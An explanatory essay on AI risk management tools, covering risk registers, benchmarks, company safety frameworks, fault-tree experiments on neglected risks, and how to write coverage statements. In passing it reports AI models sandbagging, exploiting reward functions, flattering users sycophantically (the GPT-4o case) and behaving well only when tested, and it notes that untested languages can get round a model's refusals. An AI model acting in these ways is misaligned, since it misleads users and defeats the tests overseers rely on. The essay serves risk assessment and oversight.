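# What AI risk management tools cover, and how they should treat risks nobody has anticipated

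## What risk management tools do, and the ways a risk can be missing from them

Risk management means finding out what could go wrong with an activity or product, judging how likely and serious each possibility is, and reducing the risk to a level that the people responsible will accept. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and oil refining have practised it for decades. AI companies and the governments that oversee them started much later, and they depend on a growing number of tools. A risk management tool is anything people use to find, assess or reduce risks in a repeatable way, from a one-page checklist to a long company policy.

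No risk management tool covers every risk. A test suite for a chatbot may contain thousands of questions about dangerous chemistry and none about what happens when a lonely user talks to the chatbot for six hours a day. A passing score is evidence about how the chatbot handles chemistry questions but not about how it affects the lonely user, and a reader who sees only the score cannot tell that this effect was never tested.

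### The main kinds of tool

The simplest risk management tool is a list of risks. Researchers at MIT maintain a public database of risks taken from published papers and reports. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the database held more than 1,700 entries in December 2025, in 7 domains and 24 subdomains, up from about 770 in the first release sixteen months earlier. Many of the new entries probably describe risks that were already listed, because each new source document has its own categories. Even so, growth on that scale gives little reason to think the list is now complete.

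Standards and checklists set out steps to follow. For example, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. MASK, which Elon Musk's company xAI gave as an example in its draft safety policy of February 2025, compares a language model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. The stated purpose is to evaluate honesty. Collman, Rogero and Brewer (2025), in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, object that a good score shows only that no dishonesty turned up on MASK's own items under MASK's own scoring. (The three wrote for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,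 or MIRI, and they consider an extinction-level disaster from advanced AI very likely. This particular objection does not depend on that view.)

An assessment workbook takes users through a series of questions and records their answers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents one based on methods from nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors assign each risk a likelihood band and a severity band, write down their evidence and assumptions, and receive a report card that combines the results.

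A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on how it identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on three areas of capability, including biological and chemical capabilities. A code of practice does a similar job for many companies at once. For example, the EU's voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 applies to general-purpose AI models.

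A gap in one tool can carry over to others. A safety team may start from a public list, choose a few of its risks for a framework, and then commission benchmarks for those risks. If the list lacks a risk, the framework and benchmarks will probably lack it too.

### From planning to mitigation

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides risk management into five stages, largely following ISO 31000, the general international standard. At a company about to release a general-purpose chatbot, the safety team begins with planning, where it sets the scope and objectives of the exercise and the criteria for how much risk is acceptable. In identification, the team finds and describes the risks, usually entering them in a risk register, a running record with room for assumptions and later changes. One entry might concern wrong advice about drug doses.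 In analysis, the team estimates how often the chatbot gives such advice and how much harm could follow. In evaluation, it compares the estimate with its criteria and decides whether to accept the risk. If it does not, it moves to mitigation, perhaps through more training or a rule that sends the user to a pharmacist, until the risk meets the criteria. Monitoring and review continue throughout.

During identification, the team looks for hazards and the ways they can lead to harm. A hazard is a source of potential harm, a term Ziosi and colleagues take from ISO's vocabulary. Their examples include high voltage and disease-causing agents; in an AI model, a hazard might be the ability to break into computer systems. A risk scenario describes a path from a hazard to a particular harm. ProtectUK, a British police source of security guidance, has organisations write such scenarios, setting out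 how a security failure could occur and what the consequences might be. One hazard can lead to many scenarios. A model that is good at breaking into computers could help a gang shut down a hospital, or it could accidentally damage a customer's network while doing a harmless task. A tool can therefore identify a hazard but miss most of the harm it might cause.

Every step after identification works from the risk register. Queensland Treasury's *A Guide to Risk Management* (2020), written for Australian public agencies, calls comprehensive identification crucial because a risk missed at this stage "will not be included in further analysis". The committee draft of ISO 31000 that ISO (2007) circulated for comment already contained the same warning. Nobody estimates the likelihood of a risk that isn't in the register, so nobody compares it with the risk criteria or budgets for its mitigation.

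A missing scenario also makes the total risk look too low. Suppose the register holds three scenarios, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident in a year, and the team has missed a fourth with a chance of 1 in 100. The report card will show a combined risk of about 0.3 per cent, because the missing scenario counts as zero. The real figure is about 1.3 per cent, more than four times as high.

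A measure taken against one risk can happen to reduce another that was missed. For example, to prevent fraud, a company might limit how many messages a user can send, and the limit might also protect a lonely user who would otherwise talk to the chatbot all day. But nobody will have measured that effect, and someone may later remove the limit without knowing it had this benefit.

A risk can be excluded before identification begins. Under the ISO draft, organisations decide on "specific inclusions and exclusions" during planning, and nobody then looks for the risks they exclude. The textbook chapter *Risk Identification* says that unidentified risks will go unmanaged, but that trying to list as many as possible can be a mistake. The skill is in finding the right risks and describing them at a level of detail that suits analysis. A register with two thousand vague entries may be nearly as much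 of a hindrance as one that omits a risk.

### What it means for a tool to cover a risk

A tool's coverage is the set of risks it addresses and how far it addresses each one. It may only name a risk, or it may include a test for the risk, or it may also require an action based on the test result, such as delaying a release.

When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it added a group of "Research Categories" alongside the Tracked Categories at the framework's centre. These were capabilities that might cause severe harm but did not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking, including long-range autonomy and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. OpenAI said it was still developing threat models and evaluations for them. The framework therefore covered sandbagging only in part, since it named the capability but did not yet apply the full requirements for a Tracked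 Category.

An unlisted risk is one that a tool does not name. Calling all unlisted risks "unknown unknowns" is a common mistake, and the history of that phrase helps to show why it is wrong.

### Known and unknown

At a news briefing on 12 February 2002, the US Secretary of Defense, Donald Rumsfeld, took a question about the lack of evidence that Iraq was supplying terrorist groups with weapons of mass destruction. He replied that there are known knowns; known unknowns, which are the things we know we do not know; and unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know". American weapons builders were already using the term "unknown unknowns" in the late 1960s, and had shortened it to "unk-unks". Rumsfeld left out the fourth combination, the unknown known. Later writers added it and drew all four as a grid.

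Wisakanto and colleagues adapted the grid to AI. Its axes are awareness (whether the assessors have thought of the risk at all) and understanding.

| Type of risk | AI example | Suggested methods |
|---|---|---|
| Known known: aware of it, and understand it | A system exploits its reward function (the formula that scores it in training) in an unintended but predictable way, and tests reproduce the fault | Measurement and quantification |
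| Known unknown: aware of it, but do not understand it | A sudden jump in capability, which past trends give reason to expect, though not in what form | Scenario modelling, simulation, forward-looking threat modelling |
| Unknown known: not aware of it, though the understanding exists | A blind spot in a testing method, where theory accounts for an edge case that no current test reaches | Monitoring after release, rigorous testing, critical review of assumptions |
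| Unknown unknown: neither aware of it nor understand it | A new kind of failure from a complex combination of factors, with no data or earlier sign to point to it | Adaptive threat modelling, exploration of failure modes, repeated assessment |

The last example is necessarily vague, because an unknown unknown that could be described precisely would belong in another row. Collman and colleagues give a past case, chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user has the model reason step by step. The technique brought out abilities that people had believed the models lacked. An assessor who had carefully tested those models earlier, using every method then in use, would still have missed them. For risks of this sort, Wisakanto and colleagues call for both a search and an ample buffer in the assessed level of risk.

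The grid is useful for choosing methods but less useful for finding out why a particular risk is missing from a particular tool, because it does not specify whose awareness counts. A company's researchers may know about a danger that its assessors have never encountered. The grid also does not account for deliberate omissions, since a team can fully understand a risk and still decide to leave it out.

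### Excluded, overlooked or unimagined

An excluded risk is one that a tool's makers knew of and chose to leave out. For example, two companies left out persuasion, the power of a model to change what people believe or do, and gave different reasons. OpenAI removed it from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and said it would instead handle it through the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, through limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and through its investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out the removal. Anthropic wrote in the March 2025 version of its own framework that it was consulting experts but that persuasion was "not yet sufficiently understood" to be part of its commitments.

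Collman and colleagues welcomed Anthropic's openness but rejected its reason for leaving persuasion out, which was that nobody understands the risk. They argue that a company could fairly leave persuasion out if it had good grounds to put the chance of catastrophe from it below a stated figure. This seems right, though a company would struggle to set a threshold for something it cannot yet measure. OpenAI's rules have the same difficulty. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability had to meet five criteria to count as relevant, including that the danger be measurable. Such a rule tends to exclude the risks that people understand least, unless something like the Research Categories covers them.

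The makers of a tool do not always decide which risks it leaves out. In July 2025 the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework.

A risk can also be missing from an assessment because the assessors don't know of it, though someone else does, or because they have heard of it but nothing in the assessment picks it up. In the spring of 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, because it was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, discusses the account OpenAI then published of how its review had missed this. The formal evaluations had generally looked good, and so had a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI acknowledged that staff had been discussing the risk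 of sycophancy for a while, and the company had research under way on related issues. Some expert testers had also said that the model felt slightly off. But the instructions for hands-on testing did not mention sycophancy, and no evaluation in the release process tracked it.

Collman and colleagues report that the petroleum industry often counts a risk as "Known" only when someone has formally documented it and management has either signed it off or adopted a plan to mitigate it. An "Unknown" risk is one that the institution did not expect, even if somebody knew about it. By that standard, and going by OpenAI's own account, sycophancy looks like an Unknown risk in the release process, even though it had been discussed. The rule is useful because an outsider can apply it, since it depends on whether a document exists and not on what anyone was thinking. The industry's investigators of accidents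 and near misses follow procedures designed to move risks from Unknown to Known.

The petroleum rule does not separate a risk that one technician has worried about for years from a risk that nobody has ever thought of. Only the second is fully an unknown unknown, and the remedies differ. The example of the flattering chatbot shows how they differ if we change who knew what.

If OpenAI had considered sycophancy and decided not to test for it, more brainstorming would not have helped, because the company would already have identified the risk. Users would have needed to know the reason for the decision and where, if anywhere, the company was addressing the problem, so that they could dispute the decision or run their own tests. In the actual case, OpenAI could not have given a reason because nobody had made a decision. The remedy there would have been to consult more widely, by asking the researchers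 and the uneasy testers what worried them and making sure their answers reached whoever approved the release.

If no one had ever thought of a chatbot that flatters people, consultation would not have revealed the risk. The company could still have searched for unknown risks, for instance through open-ended testing, in which testers probe a model without a fixed list of faults to look for. Because no search finds everything, it would also have needed an allowance for what remained, such as a safety margin between the assessed risk and the highest acceptable risk. Collman and colleagues compare the task to crossing a minefield, where it helps to avoid the mines one has detected and to build better detectors, but one also needs a way to avoid stepping on mines that no detector can yet find. They judged that the five company frameworks they reviewed in early 2025 largely lacked this last element.

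The label also affects who takes the blame. Calling an overlooked risk an "unknown unknown" makes the failure sound like bad luck, when a few conversations might have prevented it.

### Why general-purpose AI makes omissions likely

A general-purpose model has no single intended use for assessors to start from, as a kettle does. What it can do depends on the prompt, the tools connected to it and the products other companies build around it. Ziosi and colleagues observe that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Assessors also cannot go through the model part by part, as they would with a power grid, because a neural network does not divide into components with their own failure rates.

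AI models' capabilities change quickly. Wisakanto and colleagues note that models reached human-level scores on new tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions, within months of the tests' release. Developers can also change a model's behaviour through further training, so a risk register that was sound for one version may be out of date for the next.

There are also few AI accidents to learn from. *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry*, from Norway's offshore safety regulator Havtil, contrasts AI with established technologies, which rest on solid experience, historical data and known risks. In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), a former ExxonMobil engineer similarly writes that safety engineers usually have years or decades of records, while the leading AI companies have benchmarks. Public databases of AI incidents exist, but many depend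 on voluntary reports, so they may reflect what drew publicity more than what was most likely or most severe.

Even a good database would cover evident failures better than hidden ones. MIRI's engineer distinguishes evident failures, which show up in normal operation, from hidden ones, like a flat spare tyre that the driver discovers only when it is needed. ChatGPT's flattery was evident, and OpenAI could withdraw the update. A model that had learned to behave well only during tests would give no such signal, and the database would record its failure only after it caused harm.

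## Why a tool should say what it leaves out, and how to write that statement

Every list of risks has gaps, and users may not allow for them enough without help. In the 1970s, three psychologists tested how well people allow for such gaps, using a list of reasons why a car might not start. Participants made far too little allowance for the missing reasons, and professional mechanics did only somewhat better.

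### The car that would not start

The list was a fault tree, a diagram that begins with a failure and branches into its possible causes. Engineers use fault trees to estimate how often a complex system, such as a nuclear reactor, will fail. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein described their experiments in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in a 2012 collection). *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) repeated the instructions and the main figures.

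The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh for "All Other Problems". College students imagined 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and estimated how many delays fell under each branch. Some students saw a tree without three of the named branches. The causes on those three branches then belonged under "All Other Problems", so its share should have grown by the share that students who saw the full tree gave to the three branches.

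| Who judged, and what they saw | Given to "all other problems" | Due to "all other problems" |
|---|---|---|
| 93 students, full tree | 7.8% | |
| 29 students, no starting, ignition or mischief branches | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students, no battery, fuel or engine branches | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics, full tree | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics, no starting, ignition or mischief branches | 21.5% | 44.1% |

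The right-hand column measures consistency between groups, so it does not depend on how often batteries really fail. People gave most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. For example, when the starting, ignition and mischief branches were left out, the students' figure for the battery rose from 26.4 to 43.2 per cent.

The same pattern appeared in a second study, where people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start. *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (1985), by the same researchers, adds that people judged the tree about equally complete whether they saw all of it or only half the causes.

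The participants made these errors despite a warning in the instructions that the main categories "probably don't cover all possibilities", which was why the extra branch existed. The line "this list is not exhaustive" at the end of a test report is much the same warning, and there is little reason to expect it to work better.

Expertise seems to reduce the error without removing it. The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as laypeople, though they did a little better than that description suggests. With the same three branches missing, the mechanics moved about 41 per cent of the missing share to "all other problems", and the students moved about 16 per cent. The groups of mechanics were very small, but later studies had similar results. In the first experiment of *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence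 in Judgment* (2000), people who knew more about the subject were more accurate but still did not adjust fully. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues gave physicians short descriptions of patients and found that they tended to discount any possibility that the question did not spell out.

### Why missing items get too little weight

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for why people underestimate the causes a fault tree leaves out. The first was availability. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and an unlisted cause does not come to mind. The second was ambiguity, since people may disagree about which branch a cause belongs to. The third was credibility, since people might reasonably assume that whoever drew the tree had included everything important. The study varied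 how credible the cover story was, and separately had people think up causes and sort them into branches. Availability was a broad problem and ambiguity sometimes added to it, but credibility explained none of the underestimation.

That result affects which remedy would work. The maker has to name the missing items if users do not think of them, though a more modest tone might be enough if the problem were that users trusted the maker too much.

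Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a more general account in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, set out the mathematics. Each description A has some support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence a person has for it. If either A or B must be true, the person judges the probability of A to be:

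P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A vague description generally has less support than its specific parts have when someone names them one by one. Suppose the possibilities are A, B, C and D, and the alternative to A is just "something other than A". Its support is then:

s(not A) = w × [s(B) + s(C) + s(D)], where w lies between 0 and 1

If w were 1, people would give the unnamed possibilities their full weight. We can make a rough estimate of w from the car figures by using the shares from the full tree as the measure of support. For the first group of students with a shortened tree, the visible branches have support of 53.2 and the rest should have 46.8. The rest got only 14 per cent of the total, which implies support of about 8.7 and makes w about 0.19. The estimate is also 0.19 for the other student group, and 0.35 for the mechanics. Leaving a cause's name off the tree therefore reduced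 its weight by roughly four fifths for the students and two thirds for the mechanics.

The discount can also grow as the evidence gets stronger. Koehler and colleagues told 115 people one course a student had taken and asked them to judge, separately for each of four social sciences, how likely it was to be the student's major. The four answers should have added up to 100 per cent, but they came to more for all except seven people. The excess was larger when the course fitted the social sciences well, as statistics does, than when it was French literature. Koehler and colleagues suggest that strong evidence for the possibility in view discourages people from thinking through the others. In their model, the weight given to the other possibilities is w = 1 − b × s(A), where s(A) is the strength of the evidence for the one in view and b is a positive constant. If AI assessments work the same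 way, people will neglect unlisted risks even more when a tool has detailed and convincing evidence about the listed ones.

Fox and Clemen offer a rival explanation in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*. They think people start by dividing probability equally among the categories they are shown, then adjust too little. They found the effect even in top experts on decision analysis, and they conclude that the earlier explanations cannot fully account for it. But equal division cannot fully account for the car experiments either. With four branches, someone who started at 25 per cent for "all other problems" and moved part of the way towards the correct share would end up above 25 per cent, whereas all three groups ended up below it.

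Both probably happen. Under either explanation, an assessment form with nine boxes for kinds of cyberattack and one for "other risks" will skew its users' estimates towards cyberattacks.

Asking users to think up the missing risks themselves can backfire. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who produced many reasons for a failure gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who produced few. They found the longer task harder, and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that little was missing. People who knew less about the subject relied on this feeling, while people who knew more relied on the reasons they had recalled. A form that requires a novice to list ten more risks might therefore make the novice more confident in the original list.

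### The argument for stating the gaps

The experiments support one step in an argument that the makers of a tool should state what it leaves out. The whole argument runs as follows:

1. Companies, regulators and users base decisions on a tool's results.
2. When the results do not mention a risk, people tend to treat it as absent or small.
3. The maker can state at little cost what the tool did not examine, while for anyone else finding out is expensive or impossible.
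4. Someone who can cheaply save other people from a costly mistake should do so.
5. So the maker should state what the tool did not examine.

A headline figure can hide how uncertain an estimate is, as happened in nuclear power. *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes a three-year, $3 million study of the 1970s that used fault trees to estimate the chance of a reactor accident. Some officials wanted to prove reactors safe by comparing them with other disasters. Limited data made the calculations uncertain, but the executive summary presented very low probabilities so confidently that it hid the uncertainty. In 1978 a review committee, quoted by Slovic and colleagues, was certain that the study's margins of error were too narrow but could not say by how much.

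The evidence that people assume they are safe from risks a tool doesn't mention is good but indirect. The participants were dividing up the causes of car trouble, and a hospital manager choosing a chatbot has more at stake and may take more care. But the mechanics and physicians made the mistake in their own fields, and most buyers of AI products know less about AI than a mechanic knows about cars.

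Gaps are harder for outsiders to find in some tools than in others. Anyone can read the questions in a public benchmark and notice that none of them concerns medicine, but they can't tell from the questions which risks the makers considered and dropped, or why. SaferAI, a non-profit that scores companies' safety frameworks, would also struggle to learn about a discussion that was left out of the published text. Makers know more about these decisions, but even they can't list risks they have never thought of. The argument therefore supports a duty to describe the search, its limits and any known risks the maker left out, but not a duty to name unknown ones.

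### Attackers, lawsuits and unread warnings

Publishing a gap could help an attacker. If a company announced that it had tested a model's refusals only in English, someone who wanted instructions for a bomb would try another language. For gaps like this, the company can publish the general category and give the details to regulators and large customers in confidence. But most omissions are of no use to an attacker. Nobody can harm a school by learning that a tool did not measure whether pupils come to depend on a chatbot. Attackers can also find the language gap without being told, by trying a dozen languages in an afternoon, while a hospital manager is unlikely to run that test.

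Lawyers may object to a written list of exclusions because it may well prove that the maker knew of a danger, though courts in different countries will treat it differently. But a team that discussed a risk has probably left emails and minutes about it anyway, and a published list at least shows that the company warned its users. Fear of lawsuits creates a worse problem by encouraging makers to disclaim everything. A notice that the tool "does not address any use not expressly tested" may protect the company, but users can't learn from it which risks the tool leaves out.

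Many people won't read the statement. Fischhoff and Merz, in *The Inconvenient Public*, a study of product liability, observe that people misunderstand instructions and overlook warning labels. The car experiments are more discouraging, because the warning was part of a short task and people still made too little allowance for what was missing. But the same experiments show that people do give weight to specific items they can see. Students who saw the full tree gave the starting, ignition and mischief branches 39 per cent between them. The maker should therefore name particular omissions and put them beside the score, where a person who reads only the summary will find them. Even if most people miss the statement, one careful regulator or journalist who reads it can alert everyone else.

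Readers may take a list of exclusions to be complete. In their 2023 review of risk assessment techniques that AI companies could borrow from other industries, Koessler and Schuett warned that a taxonomy of risks can give a false sense of completeness. There is also weak evidence that a list can make people less likely to change their minds when it confirms what they already think. In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, physicians who saw a list of suggested diagnoses changed their minds more often when the list omitted the most likely diagnosis than when it included it. But neither group differed from physicians who had no list, and most of the other differences were only trends.

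Ziosi and colleagues show one way to guard against this in their catalogue of open problems in AI risk management. They include the usual disclaimer that the catalogue does not aim to be exhaustive. They also explain that an area with few listed problems is not necessarily in good shape, because people may understand it too poorly to state its problems clearly. Finally, they name three subjects they left out, including monitoring and review, and say they did so to keep the scope manageable.

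### What a coverage statement should contain

A coverage statement is a tool's own account of what it covers, what it leaves out and why, and what its results do not show. It can fit on a page.

| Part | What the maker states | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Risk domains | The kinds of harm the tool deals with | A user takes "misuse" to mean all misuse when the tests concern only fraud |
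| Sources of risk | Whether the harm comes from the model's errors, its users, outside attackers, connected software or many people's use added together | A user takes a test of deliberate attacks as evidence about accidents |
| Life-cycle stages | Training, use inside the company, release, or later updates | A buyer relies on a result that an update has made obsolete |
| Users and settings | Ages, languages, occupations, length of use | A clinic relies on tests that imitated office workers |
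| Severity range | The smallest and largest harms in view | A user assumes that a tool for minor faults would also reveal disasters |
| Depth for each risk | Whether the tool names the risk, tests for it, or requires action on the result | A user treats a risk that has only a heading as one that has a test |
| Exclusions | Each known risk left out, the reason, and who deals with it instead | Two teams each assume that the other has it |
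| Date | The versions of the tool and the model, and the last review of the list | A user trusts a list that predates a new ability |
| Meaning of a clean result | What a pass shows, and what it does not | A user reads "passed" as "safe" |

Some stages of an AI system's life cycle are easy to overlook. Anthropic's safety framework of March 2025 required measures for deployment and security. Collman and colleagues point out that it required none for training, although they believe Anthropic knows that training can itself be dangerous. If the framework had included a line for each stage, Anthropic would have had to add measures for training or justify their absence.

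For the sources of risk, a maker could start from the ways experts have missed paths to disaster before. Slovic and colleagues list several, including human error, damage that builds up slowly, and people's responses to safety measures. Dams and levees, for example, make floods rarer, but they also give people a false sense of security and encourage building on flood plains, so average yearly losses can rise. A visible safety label on a chatbot might similarly encourage parents to supervise less.

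The statement should define words like "severe" with figures. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) cites the UK's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage. A test suite for office software might only cover harms up to several levels below that, and its makers should say where its coverage stops.

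A clean test result is the hardest part of the statement to write honestly, because ordinary phrasing presents the result as a fact about the world. Collman and colleagues show this by adding, in curly brackets, the words that companies had left out. Where Google DeepMind described its approach for models that pose risks of severe harm, they changed "pose" to "{we assess to} pose". The same edit improves most safety claims. For example, "The chatbot does not give dangerous advice" becomes "reviewers found no dangerous advice in 400 test conversations". Collman and colleagues also point out that a test shows the least that a model can do, and someone with better methods may get more out of it.

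Here is a specimen for Slatewell, an invented test suite for chatbots that help pupils with homework.

> This statement, last reviewed on 12 October 2026, describes what Slatewell 2.1 covers. Schools use Slatewell to test a homework chatbot before pupils get access. It covers three risks, to different depths. For wrong answers in maths and science, it has 1,200 questions, and the makers advise against release if the chatbot gets more than 3 per cent wrong. For sexual or violent content, it has 400 test conversations but no pass mark. For replies to pupils who mention self-harm, it has no test, only a checklist for a human reviewer. The tests imitate the chatbot's ordinary mistakes and pupils' attempts to get round its rules, but not outside attackers or faults in connected software. Every conversation is in English, lasts less than 20 minutes and imitates a pupil aged 11 to 16. The tool covers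 harms ranging from a wrong homework answer to serious injury to one pupil, but not harm to many schools at once. The makers left out three risks they know of. Pupils may come to depend on the chatbot and stop attempting work alone. This could be serious, but a test would take at least a term, so schools should compare pupils' unaided marks each term. Privacy needs a separate audit, which the school must arrange. The makers have not yet examined voice conversations and advise schools to switch them off. To look for other risks, they interviewed nine teachers and two child psychologists, but no pupils. A clean result means that, on the day of the test, the chatbot met the pass mark for wrong answers and reviewers saw nothing unsuitable in the 400 conversations. It does not show that the chatbot is safe for pupils, and it no longer applies once the supplier changes the model.

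An advertisement for Slatewell could truthfully claim that it "covers self-harm", but a school that reads the statement will learn that this coverage consists of a checklist. The sentence about interviews also gives the school a hint about where surprises may come from.

### Reasons for leaving out a known risk

Slatewell left out voice conversations because its makers had not got to them yet. That is an acceptable reason for a small tool if they say so. A safety framework for the most capable models needs better reasons, because its omissions can affect people who will never use those models.

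The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, says safety frameworks are especially valuable for risks with four features. The model increases the danger more than existing tools such as search engines do. The harm could be severe and large in scale, such as tens of billions of dollars in damage. There is a credible way for the harm to happen, even if it is unlikely. The harm could be instantaneous or irreversible. The Forum also recommends using these features to decide whether a newly found risk belongs in a framework.

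This is a sensible way to choose which risks deserve the most drastic measures, such as a halt to development, and many companies have other policies for other risks. But the features leave gaps that a company should point out. A harm that spreads slowly, such as a gradual loss of skill among people who rely on AI, could be enormous and still not count as sudden or irreversible. The comparison with existing tools also changes over time, because those tools include other companies' models. If a rival has already released a model with some dangerous ability, the next company can argue that its own model adds little risk, and so can the one after that. The Forum calls this problem "risk creep" and discusses it for thresholds that companies set using the same comparison.

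The Forum's members also don't entirely agree on which risks qualify. Each framework covers at least two of three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour, such as a model acting against human intentions. A reader therefore can't assume that any one framework covers all three.

Another common reason for leaving out a risk is that something else covers it, as OpenAI said when it moved persuasion from its framework to its other policies. This reason is better than most because a reader can check it. But those policies mainly govern what a model does and how people use it after release, whereas a capability that the framework tracks can delay the release itself. The risk still had some coverage, but at a different depth, and a good statement would record that change. If a tool's developers were told by someone outside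 to leave out a risk, as NIST was with misinformation, users need to know this so that they don't mistake the exclusion for a finding that the risk is harmless.

Anthropic said it left persuasion out in March 2025 because the capability was not yet understood well enough. But in the same document, the company undertook to make a compelling case that no threat model outside its evaluations represented "a substantial amount of risk". Collman and colleagues call extreme persuasive ability an obvious counterexample. Persuasion might pose little risk, but Anthropic cannot make a compelling case for that while saying the capability is not well enough understood.

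Anthropic has since revised its policy, so the passage is an example of a kind of reason, not a statement of the company's present position. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all issued second versions of their frameworks, and such updates may change which risks are in scope. Each exclusion therefore needs a date as well as a reason.

### Is "not yet measurable" a good reason?

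OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a capability required the risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was already possible, and either instantaneous or irremediable. All but measurability closely resemble the Forum's features.

This has some merit, because a framework relies on thresholds, which need measurements. Commitments about vague dangers are hard to enforce, and a long list of them might distract from the ones a company can keep. The Forum also warns developers against becoming overly speculative.

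But the size of a risk doesn't depend on whether anyone can measure it. Measurability depends on how much work people have done, and companies do much of that work themselves. If a risk stays out of the framework until a test exists, and the company builds tests mainly for risks in the framework, the risk may stay out indefinitely. The criterion would also exclude too much if companies applied it strictly. The Forum acknowledges that estimates of the most serious AI risks are still largely qualitative, and that the numbers often come from asking experts. So the risks already in the frameworks are measurable only in a loose sense, and it is hard to see why persuasion should face a stricter standard.

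"Not yet measurable" is a good reason for a benchmark to leave out a risk, because a benchmark only measures. For a safety framework, it justifies covering the risk in less depth but not leaving it out, because a company can restrict political uses of a model, release it in stages or pay for research without a reliable test of how persuasive the model is. OpenAI's Research Categories, which named some capabilities before the company had finished tests for them, are closer to the right approach.

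Collman and colleagues would go further and have the company put a number on its uncertainty, even if the number is a guess. But people's guesses can be too precise. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give a range that should contain the true value 98 per cent of the time, the value falls outside it in 20 to 50 per cent of cases. In one study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could go before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that should have had an even chance of containing the correct height, but none of the seven ranges contained it.

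A guess of this kind is still useful because it gives outsiders something to dispute. The company should give a wide range and say who produced it. It should also state what it will do about the risk in the meantime, what evidence would lead it to move the risk into the main part of the framework, and when it will next review the risk.

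## How to measure coverage against a reference list

A coverage statement can name only the gaps that a tool's makers know about. To find others, someone has to compare the tool with a longer list that other people drew up. A list used in this way is called a reference list. The comparison has five steps:

1. Choose a reference list and record its version.
2. Match each item in the tool to the risks on the list that it addresses.
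3. Grade how far the tool deals with each risk.
4. Have a second person repeat the matching and grading without seeing the first person's answers.
5. Report the gaps by name, along with the figures.

The arithmetic is easy. Most of the difficulty is in matching and grading, where two careful people can reach different answers.

### One checklist, three coverage figures

Suppose a city council has a checklist for buying AI systems, and an auditor wants to know how much it covers. The auditor uses the MIT repository's 24 risk categories (called subdomains) as the reference list and sorts them by what the checklist does about each.

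| What the checklist does | Risk categories | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Sets a threshold that changes the decision to buy | Unfair discrimination; loss of privacy; lack of capability or robustness | 3 |
| Has a test but no threshold | Toxic content; false or misleading information; security weaknesses in the AI system | 3 |
| Only names the risk | Unequal performance across groups; fraud and scams; overreliance; inequality and worse jobs; environmental harm; lack of transparency | 6 |
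| Does not name the risk | Pollution of the information ecosystem; large-scale disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks and weapons; loss of human agency; concentration of power; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks | 12 |

The checklist names 12 of the 24 categories (50 per cent), has a test for 6 (25 per cent), and has a threshold that changes a decision for 3 (12.5 per cent). All three figures are defensible, so the auditor should publish them all and explain what each one measures. Naming the missing categories matters at least as much, because readers cannot tell from "50 per cent" that the checklist omits cyberattacks.

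The council might object that AI welfare and a race between AI developers are not a local buyer's concern. If the auditor drops both categories, the first figure rises to 55 per cent. The objection is reasonable, but it is better to keep all 24 categories in the calculation and mark these two as excluded risks, with the council's reason. Otherwise, excluding every category a tool lacks would raise its coverage to 100 per cent.

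Few items match a category exactly. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a list of risks for use in AI audits, grades its matches with other frameworks as close, weaker or absent. Its summary table gives each broad category the best grade found among its subcategories. This quickly shows where two frameworks overlap, but it can overstate how much, because a category with only one close match among ten subcategories still gets the top grade. The council's auditor should match items at the most detailed level available.

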